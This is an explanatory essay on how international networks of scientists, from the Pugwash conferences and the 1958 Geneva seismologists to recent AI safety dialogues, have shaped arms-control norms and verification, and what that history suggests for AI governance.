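# International networks of scientists and their influence on AI norms and verification

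## What scientists' networks are and how they could influence governments

Since the 1950s, scientists from rival countries have met outside official diplomacy to discuss dangerous technologies, propose limits on them and work out how to check compliance. In July 1957 a small group that included Soviet and American physicists met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, which only three governments then possessed. In September 2024 computer scientists from China and the West spent three days in Venice discussing the risks of artificial intelligence. According to the organisers' announcement, IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), they signed a joint statement and presented it to policymakers on the second day. The format had changed little since Pugwash. But states built the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most of the AI systems that worried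 the scientists in Venice, so today's researchers have to reach companies as well as governments.

Both meetings belong to what can be called a scientist-led transnational network, in which scientists from several countries work together on a policy problem without acting as official negotiators. Such networks often try to establish a norm, which is a shared expectation about how states, firms or researchers should behave, whether or not any law requires it. Proposing a norm is not enough to establish it. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI, meaning outright bans on certain behaviours, capabilities or uses. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described the call as unlikely to change concrete governance, largely because the US government opposed such agreements.

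Networks also work on verification. In arms control, this means the ways one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by being able to detect violations. One way is on-site inspection, in which outsiders visit a place where a violation could occur. AI engineers use the word differently. In Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), verification means assessing whether a system works as specified. A model could pass that test even if its developer broke a treaty limit on computation. Most current proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because the frontier advances, a limit written for this year's frontier systems may cover ordinary ones a few years later.

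Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track I meetings are official talks, which the United States Institute of Peace's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* describes as formal discussions, typically between high-level political and military leaders. Track II, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, covers talks among outside experts only. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) describes Track 1.5 participants as officials in a quasi-official capacity, and Track II participants as academics, journalists and other experts.

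Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a recent example of official talks, an international AI meeting where a White House adviser spoke for the United States and a European Commission director-general for the EU. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities, which NTI runs, as an example of Track 1.5. The Venice meeting began as Track II and moved towards Track 1.5 once policymakers arrived. The labels also blur because a nominal outsider may come with something close to instructions from home. Such a person is less independent but possibly more useful, because someone at home will be waiting for a report.

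### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The best-known account of why governments listen to such people comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share:

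- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would relieve it;
- tests of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

A physicist working on arms control in 1960 might have believed that nuclear war must not happen, that some weapons make a first strike more tempting than other weapons do, that calculations can show which ones, and that governments should negotiate limits on them.

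These conditions exclude most groups that lobby governments. An interest group has values and a goal, but Haas expects members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, to withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence undermines their causal beliefs. A profession has methods and a body of knowledge but no shared view of what ought to happen. In the politics of whaling, he counts the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, the industry's managers as an economic interest group and the environmentalists as a lobbying coalition.

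AI researchers as a whole look like a profession on this test rather than an epistemic community, partly because they disagree about causes. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a bdnews24 report, describes an open letter of October 2026 on containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. He has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk. The signatories could still form an epistemic community, much as Haas thinks Keynesians can within economics. They do not need to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms controllers of the Cold War were several factions that shared some common ground and the same rivals.

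Haas's causal account starts with leaders who must choose under uncertainty, lacking either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge where each option would lead. They do not always notice this, and often seek help only after a crisis, though a scientific finding can also be the shock that prompts them. Uncertainty also weakens the usual influence of power politics, because leaders who cannot tell which policy serves them have trouble identifying their allies.

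At that point, governments want an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, rather than raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Experts can explain cause and effect, show how one issue affects others, help a state work out where its interests lie, and help draft the policy. The claim about interests is the most ambitious because, if Haas is right, governments sometimes learn what their interests are from experts instead of starting with fixed ones. Officials still make the choice, but experts narrow it beforehand when they rule out some options as unworkable.

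In the last step, members of the community win posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their view of the problem becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. Haas thinks cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first made it possible. Ideas also cross borders, either through conferences, journals and joint research or because one government adopts an idea and presses it on another. Adler's case followed the second route. A national group of American experts developed the theory of nuclear arms control, and the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations. The theory then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

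Haas himself wrote that experts may shape the form of a policy, but that how far states act on experts' preferences still depends heavily on the international distribution of power. One study in his collection, on the economists who planned the post-war monetary order, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. Earlier research had found that links between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became more prominent. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, similarly concluded that cooperation may depend on how far states put their power behind practices that experts helped to create. US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s may illustrate this. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of that cooperation, notes that many joint programmes showed promise and then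 faltered, and that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

The theory contains a tension that matters a good deal for AI. A shock makes leaders want expert advice, but it also pushes the issue up the agenda to the level where experts have the least influence. Expert consensus also does not always favour cooperation. In talks on international commodity agreements, the parties became convinced, as their knowledge improved, that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

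### Five channels and five kinds of state backing

Haas is mainly interested in advisers and officials. Scientists have other routes to policy as well, and the main ones are these:

- Private advice: scientists counsel officials out of public view, as the President's Science Advisory Committee did for Eisenhower in the late 1950s.
- Shared concepts: scientists supply the ideas in which officials on both sides come to think, as American arms-control theorists did before the 1972 treaty.
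- Public persuasion: scientists address the press and voters in the hope of moving governments, as about 400 researchers from 34 countries did with the October 2026 letter.
- Technical demonstration: scientists show that a disputed method works, as American seismologists did in 1986 when they set up instruments near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site.
- Members who take office: a scientist joins the government, as Jerome Wiesner of Eisenhower's committee did when he became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

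Scientists can publish a public letter without any government's consent, but the other routes need some state backing, which can take several forms. The least a government can give is permission. bdnews24 reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. A government can also open sites or data, as Moscow did for the American seismologists, or provide money. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, had funded more than 100 dialogue projects by 2016.

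A government can also give scientists a formal mandate. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of scientific reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while the experts kept full discretion over the content. Finally, a government can adopt what scientists propose, as the US government did with arms control.

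A network that has one kind of backing does not automatically gain another. The Bletchley reports have about as broad a mandate as any scientific exercise on AI, yet the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, and their chair says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that slow progress on managing risks leaves the next move to policymakers. Fisher and colleagues also describe a drawback of backing, which the scholar Herman Kraft called an autonomy dilemma. Participants close to officials get privileged information and more influence, but their analysis becomes less critical.

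### How influence can be shown

Showing that scientists were near a decision is much easier than showing that they changed it. The simplest check is timing, since a proposal has to come before the decision it supposedly caused, but passing that check proves little. According to Fisher and colleagues, David Capie's study of dialogues in Southeast Asia concluded that ideas are most likely to move into policy when decision makers are already looking for new ones, and a leader who is looking may find the same idea somewhere else.

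Documents are better evidence of scientists' influence, especially government papers written before the outcome was known. If a briefing or draft treaty contains the scientists' own terms or thresholds, it is hard to deny that the drafters borrowed them. Haas suggests looking for experts who appear repeatedly on delegation lists, drafted background reports or briefed diplomats.

A historian can use such papers to try to trace who carried a proposal to government, which office took it up and what changed as a result. For an agreement between rivals, the ideas have to reach decision makers on both sides. Esra Cuhadar compared four Israeli–Palestinian Track II processes that shared the same type of conflict and dialogue. Processes were less successful when their ideas reached only one side's decision makers, however close the participants were to those in power. Such comparisons are scarce,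 and most of the evidence on how unofficial talks influence official ones comes from single cases.

The hardest part of assessing experts' influence is working out what governments would have done without them. Haas asks researchers to identify the credible outcomes that expert influence ruled out, and to test other explanations for leaders' decisions. He also recommends comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its activity. The method is sound, but it rarely gives clear results because states have reacted differently to the same expert consensus, for reasons of their own.

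Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to share the blame if it fails. This possibility needs particular attention because the dates would fit and the papers would be full of the experts' language, even though the policy would have come without them. Haas points out, however, that experts consulted for political reasons may still steer policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. It therefore helps to ask separately whether scientists affected the decision to act and whether they affected the content of the resulting policy.

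Participants' memoirs seldom settle either question. Wiesner wrote that his work on a defence study in the 1950s convinced him that no military effort could protect Americans in a global nuclear war. His account is good evidence of what he believed, and Haas lists biographical accounts among the sources for establishing experts' beliefs. But it is weak evidence of what influenced a president's decisions, because Wiesner saw only part of the president's political calculations and dealings with other advisers. Memoirists also write knowing the outcome, and have some reason to overstate their own role in it.

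Lists of treaties also have limits as evidence of scientists' influence. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 missile-defence treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and says that the Pugwash conferences won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize "for these efforts". Scientists did discuss those subjects, but the governments that signed also had military, financial and diplomatic motives, and a list of treaties does not show how much each mattered. It also omits failed proposals, so readers cannot tell how often scientists pressed for an agreement without getting one.

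## The Pugwash conferences, the test ban and missile defence, 1955 to 1972

The Pugwash conferences grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a public appeal written in response to the hydrogen bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell read it to a packed hall in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. The manifesto asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

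No Soviet scientist signed Russell's statement. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a collection that draws partly on Soviet archives, suggest one reason. Russell sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn in April 1955. Skobeltsyn's reply, which the Communist Party leadership approved, was cautiously favourable, but he wanted to meet and edit the final text. The statement came out before any meeting took place.

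A conference would have had little point without Soviet scientists, who needed their government's permission to travel. In October 1956, in the Welsh village of Chirk, Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who had been a party member since 1932. According to Topchiev's notes, Russell promised to keep disputed political questions off the agenda and predicted that governments would eventually have to take account of scientists' opinions. The organisers had planned to meet in India in January 1957 but dropped the plan after the Suez crisis. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, to pay for a meeting at his estate in Pugwash.

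Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. Seven were from the United States, three from the Soviet Union, three from Japan, and the rest from Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. The party leadership in Moscow had approved the Soviet delegation, which also included Vladimir Pavlichenko. He was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Topchiev reported to the Academy afterwards that there had been fierce political disagreements, especially between the Americans and the Soviets. He gave no details, and stressed that scientists from different systems could find a common language.

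### How the conferences worked

The conferences were by invitation only, and a Continuing Committee chose the participants, often on personal recommendation. By 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one. They came as individuals, but the Western organisers liked to include people with government connections, who could pass ideas on discreetly and whose presence made it harder to dismiss Pugwash as a communist front. According to *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), most participants had some access to policymakers, often as government advisers.

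The published proceedings left out many of the private conversations. Donald Brennan, an American arms-control analyst, wrote some of them down after the two conferences of August and September 1962, in Cambridge and London. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes a lunch at which he tried to answer a standard Soviet objection, that arms inspectors would give away the positions of Soviet missiles. He proposed putting the missiles on mobile launchers and delaying the inspectors' reports. A missile would then have moved out of range of the blast by the time an attacker learned where it had been.

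His guest, the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky, apparently missed the point but kept the scratch paper. When Brennan tried again in London, the physicist Lev Artsimovich understood it and also took the sketches, along with a drawing of a remote combination lock that would stop a field commander from using a nuclear weapon without authority. Brennan believed the lock was new to Artsimovich and that he would take the idea home. But Brennan could not know what happened to the papers in Moscow, and he did not expect the inspection scheme to come up in the official talks at Geneva.

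Governments also used the meetings. Just after the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech on preventing accidental war, an official in the defence secretary's office airmailed copies to London. Brennan and the economist Wassily Leontief handed them to most of the English-speaking Soviet participants, one of whom promised to translate the speech and circulate it at home.

The Soviet delegates were less free. They had helped plan an international journal on arms control, but in London they told their fellow editors that they could not distribute a Russian edition, at least at first. Brennan guessed that Soviet officials did not want to print papers on sensitive subjects if they could not edit them.

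Eaton's money also caused trouble. He paid for some of the early conferences, befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and received the International Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Kraft and Sachse's collection cites the memoir of a Soviet interpreter, who recalled that the Soviet government did not take Eaton's offers of mediation seriously but wanted the propaganda. Soviet newspapers presented Pugwash as a worldwide association of scientists whose views matched the Communist Party's.

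### The black boxes and the test ban

The strongest documentary evidence that Pugwash reached national leaders comes from the negotiations to ban nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government saw inspection as a cover for espionage.

At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way round this. The Federation of American Scientists (1962) described the plan in its newsletter. Unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment, soon known as "black boxes", would stand on the territory of the nuclear powers. An international authority would periodically receive the boxes, check them and analyse the records. With enough stations, the scientists argued, the authority would need to request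 "very few on-site inspections".

The proposal reached Kennedy and Khrushchev within weeks. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions worthy of intensive development. He added that his own scientists thought many more stations would be needed than the two or three in earthquake zones that Khrushchev had mentioned.

On 19 December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev suggested three sites for automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union and accepted on-site inspection in principle. Kennedy replied on 28 December, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), that all three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and that stations there would help to detect events but do little to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent,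 perhaps with others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan to reduce the number on Soviet soil. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

Khrushchev and Kennedy disagreed about whose idea it was. Khrushchev called it a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In his first message Kennedy had singled out the contributions of two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, but in December he said that his advisers had reported it to him as a Soviet proposal. He also pointed out that the American signatories did not represent the government, had not discussed the matter with responsible officials and included no seismologists.

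Each leader had a reason for his version. Khrushchev stood to gain if the West had already endorsed the scheme, and Kennedy did not want three private citizens to commit the United States. The dispute also reached the *New York Times*, where Rotblat (1962), writing as Pugwash's secretary-general, said that Russell had described the scheme correctly and that Henry Kissinger, who had attended the Cambridge conference, was wrong to challenge him. Rotblat still promised to follow the agreed procedure for public comments about the conferences.

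American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned control posts and inspections. The six scientists added the claim that a large network of these stations could replace most of the inspections, and the Western governments rejected that claim. According to Hansard (1962), the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament on 19 December that unmanned stations could help but could not remove the need for some on-site inspection.

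In January 1963 the American arms-control director, William Foster, read Soviet diplomats a list of suggestions for automatic stations in the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records his warning that the list had no bearing on the "key item", the number of inspections.

The argument over that number had begun with conflicting accounts of what an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister. Khrushchev believed Dean had said that the United States might accept two to four inspections a year. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten, already a cut from an earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, reported that the Americans had come down to seven and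 that the talks were deadlocked.

The Americans wanted to base the number of inspections on the science. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, one of their negotiators reported telling the Soviet side that there must be a reasonable scientific relationship between the number of unidentified events and the number of inspections. On that logic, better instruments should have lowered the American figure, and it did fall. But Khrushchev had told Kennedy that he considered inspection unnecessary and offered two or three visits only to get an agreement. Whether he could accept a fourth was a political question that better seismology could not settle.

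In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) attributes this omission to the failure to agree on inspections.

The scientists' proposal therefore influenced several months of negotiation but not the treaty itself. It may not have produced a new Soviet concession, since the Crimson noted that Moscow had already offered three inspections a year between 1959 and 1961. The partial ban was also an old option. In autumn 1962, the United States and Britain had submitted a United Nations resolution offering a partial ban without controls as an alternative to a full ban with international verification. On 28 September, Khrushchev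 had written of a treaty covering the same three environments, with a moratorium on underground tests. The University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records Kennedy reading this aloud to his advisers.

The episode may still have helped indirectly, as Pugwash's defenders can argue, by keeping the two leaders writing to each other about a test ban and making some form of agreement look attainable. But the missile crisis had just given both men a powerful reason to want an agreement, and it is impossible to tell from the letters how much each contributed.

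### How the argument against missile defence travelled

The second claim concerns the idea that a country can make itself less safe by defending its cities against missiles. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. The surviving 100 could still devastate the attacker's cities, so attacking would make no sense. If the attacker also had 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, they would be of little use against all 1,000 but might stop the 100 that survived. The other side would therefore have a strong incentive to build more missiles, and its rival might respond with more interceptors or missiles of its own.

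American arms-control thinkers worked this out in the late 1950s and early 1960s, as part of a broader theory about which weapons made a first strike tempting. The theory implied that the United States should perhaps leave its cities undefended even when it could defend them. *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler's study of these thinkers, cites a historian's finding that most senior American officers thought such theories odd. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, nonetheless came to speak of an "action-reaction phenomenon" driving the arms race.

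Pugwash was one of the places where Soviet scientists heard the argument. At its conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American study group, usually named after the chemist Paul Doty, met for about ten years from 1965. Americans and Soviets had been discussing such a group at Pugwash conferences since 1960. Brennan's notes list the five Soviet members of the group's planning committee in 1962, including Topchiev, Talensky and Pavlichenko, who was the KGB's man at the first conference.

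If the scientists did persuade the Soviet government to limit missile defences, it took them years. In November 1964, ten months after the Udaipur conference, the government paraded what appeared to be a missile-defence interceptor through Moscow. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's case against missile defences. The two governments did not sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty until May 1972. It limited each side to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, far too few to protect a whole country.

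The scientists also met resistance in Washington. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence were against it. The Johnson administration still planned a light national defence called Sentinel, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. The Nixon administration replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, whose main purpose was to protect missile silos.

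### Adler's and Evangelista's explanations

Adler argued that the crucial steps happened inside the United States, and that Soviet officials then encountered the theory in negotiations as well as through scientists. He called Pugwash a "switchboard", a place where people made and maintained connections. On this account, the ideas could have reached Moscow through other channels.

Brennan found evidence for those other lines in 1962. Talensky told his working group that the Soviet Union had taken American theories about protecting missiles by keeping them mobile very seriously. Talensky spoke no English, and most of the Soviet participants who did seemed not to know the Western literature on strategy. Brennan concluded that translations were circulating in Moscow, or that Talensky had heard the theories from colleagues who never came to the conferences, but he recognised that the general might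 have been speaking for effect.

Evangelista (1999) argues in *Unarmed forces* that the influence of a transnational group depends on how each state is organised, and uses this to explain why the closed Soviet state listened to scientists. Power in the Soviet Union was concentrated at the top. Few people could reach the leader, but a scientist who persuaded him might see policy change quickly, because few others had to agree. American scientists could approach Congress, the press and many agencies, but so could their opponents, and an idea needed a broad coalition before it became policy.

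The test-ban letters fit this fairly well. In a single reply, Khrushchev agreed to relocate seismic stations, whereas Kennedy cited Congress's concern as one reason for insisting on inspections. The contrast has limits, since in Brac's account factions opposed to compromise restrained both leaders. Evangelista's argument also implies that influence in a centralised state is fragile. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and scientists who had relied on access to him had to win over his successors.

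The two accounts are mostly compatible. Adler explains where the idea came from, and Evangelista explains how Soviet leaders could come to consider it. They differ on how much Pugwash mattered. If Adler is right, the treaty might have looked much the same without the conferences, provided American negotiators had brought the same theory to the official talks. Evangelista's account implies that Soviet scientists who already understood the argument were needed to make it acceptable to their leaders.

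The evidence does not settle this. Adler published in 1992, before historians had much access to Soviet records, and relied on memoirs, interviews, congressional testimony and published Soviet writing. Some of the timing is suggestive, since Soviet military writers began to discuss changes in doctrine in 1964 and 1965, soon after Udaipur, though they could have had reasons of their own. Adler lists other Soviet motives for a treaty. Soviet leaders saw that the Americans had a technological lead and were about to put several warheads on each missile. They also wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy.

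Evangelista used Russian archives and interviewed participants on both sides. In interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), he says that the archives did not contain as much as one might hope. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review with the same title as the book, Abrams (2001) found the argument powerful and praised how carefully Evangelista tested it against other explanations.

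Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that Pugwash's influence is likely to remain hard to trace, because many government papers on nuclear weapons are still classified and informal conversations leave few records. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which leaders make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

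### Whether governments and laboratories used the scientists

Sceptics can argue that the scientists' ideas reached the leaders but changed nothing. The Soviet party leadership chose the first delegation and placed a KGB informant in it, and the party press publicised Pugwash when its views suited Soviet policy. Khrushchev cited the black boxes because they might spare him inspections he already disliked. Some critics have gone further and described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

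Kraft and colleagues reply that Soviet attempts to influence Western debates about peace are well documented, but that their effect on policy is far from clear. The private conversations also do not look much like propaganda. Artsimovich first responded to the combination lock as a good engineer would, saying that the remote headquarters controlling it would become an attractive target for attack. Rotblat said in 1998 that a few Soviet participants had plainly come to promote the party line but that most were genuine scientists. As a founder of Pugwash he was hardly neutral, but Brennan, who was quick to notice empty speeches, also found Soviet participants worth talking to.

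The possibility that leaders already wanted these agreements is harder to dismiss. It would explain the decision to negotiate better than the content of the ABM Treaty. Both governments had military and economic reasons to limit their arms, but a government that only wanted to save money or improve relations could have agreed to cut offensive missiles first and left defences alone. To strictly limit defences, the two sides needed some reason to think that defences were part of the problem, and American scientists and strategists had supplied one.

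The historian Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability* raises a different objection, about the American experts' own interests. An essay on the book, also titled *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), summarises it as the story of a "doctrine of development without deployment". Experts opposed deploying certain weapons but supported continued research on them, and the research paid for a good deal of Cold War science. The same people could advise the government, advocate arms control in public and work privately for weapons manufacturers.

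Wilson's most striking example is an article on missile defence that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in 1968. As Matias retells it, they submitted a draft that supported the system, and the editors guided them towards one that opposed it. The article later became a model for independent scientists who criticised weapons in public. Many of these scientists did not know that Bethe and Garwin held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

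If this is right, it weakens the idea that arms controllers were disinterested experts who followed the evidence. It also suggests why some options got little attention. People whose laboratories depended on missile-defence research were unlikely to propose banning it, and the ABM Treaty left much of that research legal.

But a financial interest does not make an argument wrong. Bethe and Garwin understood how an attacker could defeat interceptors partly because they had worked on weapons, and other physicists could check their reasoning. Manufacturers stood to earn far more from a national defence system than from research contracts, so opposing deployment was a poor way to serve their interests. American contracts also cannot explain why any Soviet scientist found the argument convincing. Wilson's evidence is more useful for identifying which proposals the experts left out than for judging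 whether they were right about missile defence.

### Pugwash's claims to particular treaties

Christiansen and Simonen credit Pugwash with helping to lay the groundwork for seven agreements. Its role is best documented for the 1963 test ban, in the leaders' own letters, but the Pugwash proposal concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. The scientists' argument most closely matches the final terms of the ABM Treaty, but the Doty group, the American government and published literature that Soviet readers could obtain also contributed to that treaty.

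The case that Pugwash influenced the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who considered the conferences important for generating ideas that shaped the treaty. But the superpowers had an obvious interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and would probably have pursued such a treaty without encouragement from scientists.

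The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles, which came out of the same talks as the ABM Treaty, is similarly hard to trace to Pugwash. Scientists who discussed missile defence inevitably discussed offensive missiles too, but Christiansen and Simonen list no Pugwash proposal behind the agreement's limits.

Pugwash also held meetings on biological and chemical weapons, so it plausibly contributed to the conventions of 1972 and 1993, though the meetings alone don't show how much. The case for its influence on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles depends on the unusual access that Soviet scientists had to Mikhail Gorbachev, so it provides little evidence of what the conferences could do under his predecessors.

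One better-documented success, which involved no treaty, was a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War, produced at a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and Kissinger could pass their reports to Washington. McNamara later credited these contacts with laying the foundation for peace negotiations. The channel worked because both governments trusted the messengers enough to use them, and it required no scientific expertise.

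## Government-appointed seismologists and the test ban's monitoring system, 1958 to 1996

Four years before the Pugwash scientists proposed their black boxes, governments appointed their own scientists to work out how to police a nuclear test ban. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada meeting with separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

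The two sides disagreed about what the meeting was for. President Eisenhower had called such studies the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions into effect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the experts were there to determine whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

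The experts soon agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the atmosphere, and that underwater sound would reveal tests at sea. A deep underground test would give off only seismic waves, and the experts had data from just one, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. Those data were disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After seismologists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska, but that recording showed many other signals of similar size on the same day.

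The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The head of the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

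Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but they did not agree on who would order an inspection. The Western experts wanted one after every suspicious event that the network could not identify. The Soviet experts wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member nation. The next day, Eisenhower nonetheless proposed that formal negotiations begin in October.

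### How the agreement came apart

In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the network would not work as well as the experts had thought. New underground tests in Nevada's Hardtack II series suggested that an explosion of a given yield produced weaker seismic waves than Rainier had implied. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so many more of them would look like a five-kiloton test. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 such earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

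Soviet officials at first refused to consider the American data from the Hardtack II explosions because the Americans had used different seismometers from those specified at Geneva. When a technical working group met later that year, the Soviets had better objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two largest explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also included stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the signals, which lowered their average magnitude.

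The working group also heard about a way to hide underground tests. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would squeeze the surrounding rock without permanently deforming it, and that this could weaken the seismic signal up to 300-fold. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, helped him present the theory and later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". The Russians accepted the theory in principle but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought the reduction was probably closer to tenfold.

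The working group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached separate Soviet, British and American conclusions to its report. The negotiations ended in January 1962 without a treaty. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so it did not need the Geneva network, which was never built.

Richards and Zavales show that Romney's testimony was much too pessimistic. He estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, but the later figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated how well a network could detect small events and how strong a signal an explosion would produce. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union or China resembled a five-kiloton explosion. Official experts had secret test data that private scientists lacked, but in 1959 there were too few data to support firm conclusions either way.

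Governments also asked the experts how much undetected testing would be tolerable under a treaty. Richards and Zavales point out that this was a political question. Better data would not have settled it, because two seismologists could agree that a network would miss some one-kiloton tests and still disagree about whether that mattered.

The failure brought seismology a great deal of money. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on the subject, and the Berkner panel recommended about $18 million. The resulting programme had cost about $450 million by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. It paid for about 125 standard stations around the world and a large array in Norway. An array is a group of seismometers whose recordings analysts shift slightly in time and add together, so that signals from a chosen direction reinforce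 one another and much of the background noise cancels out.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

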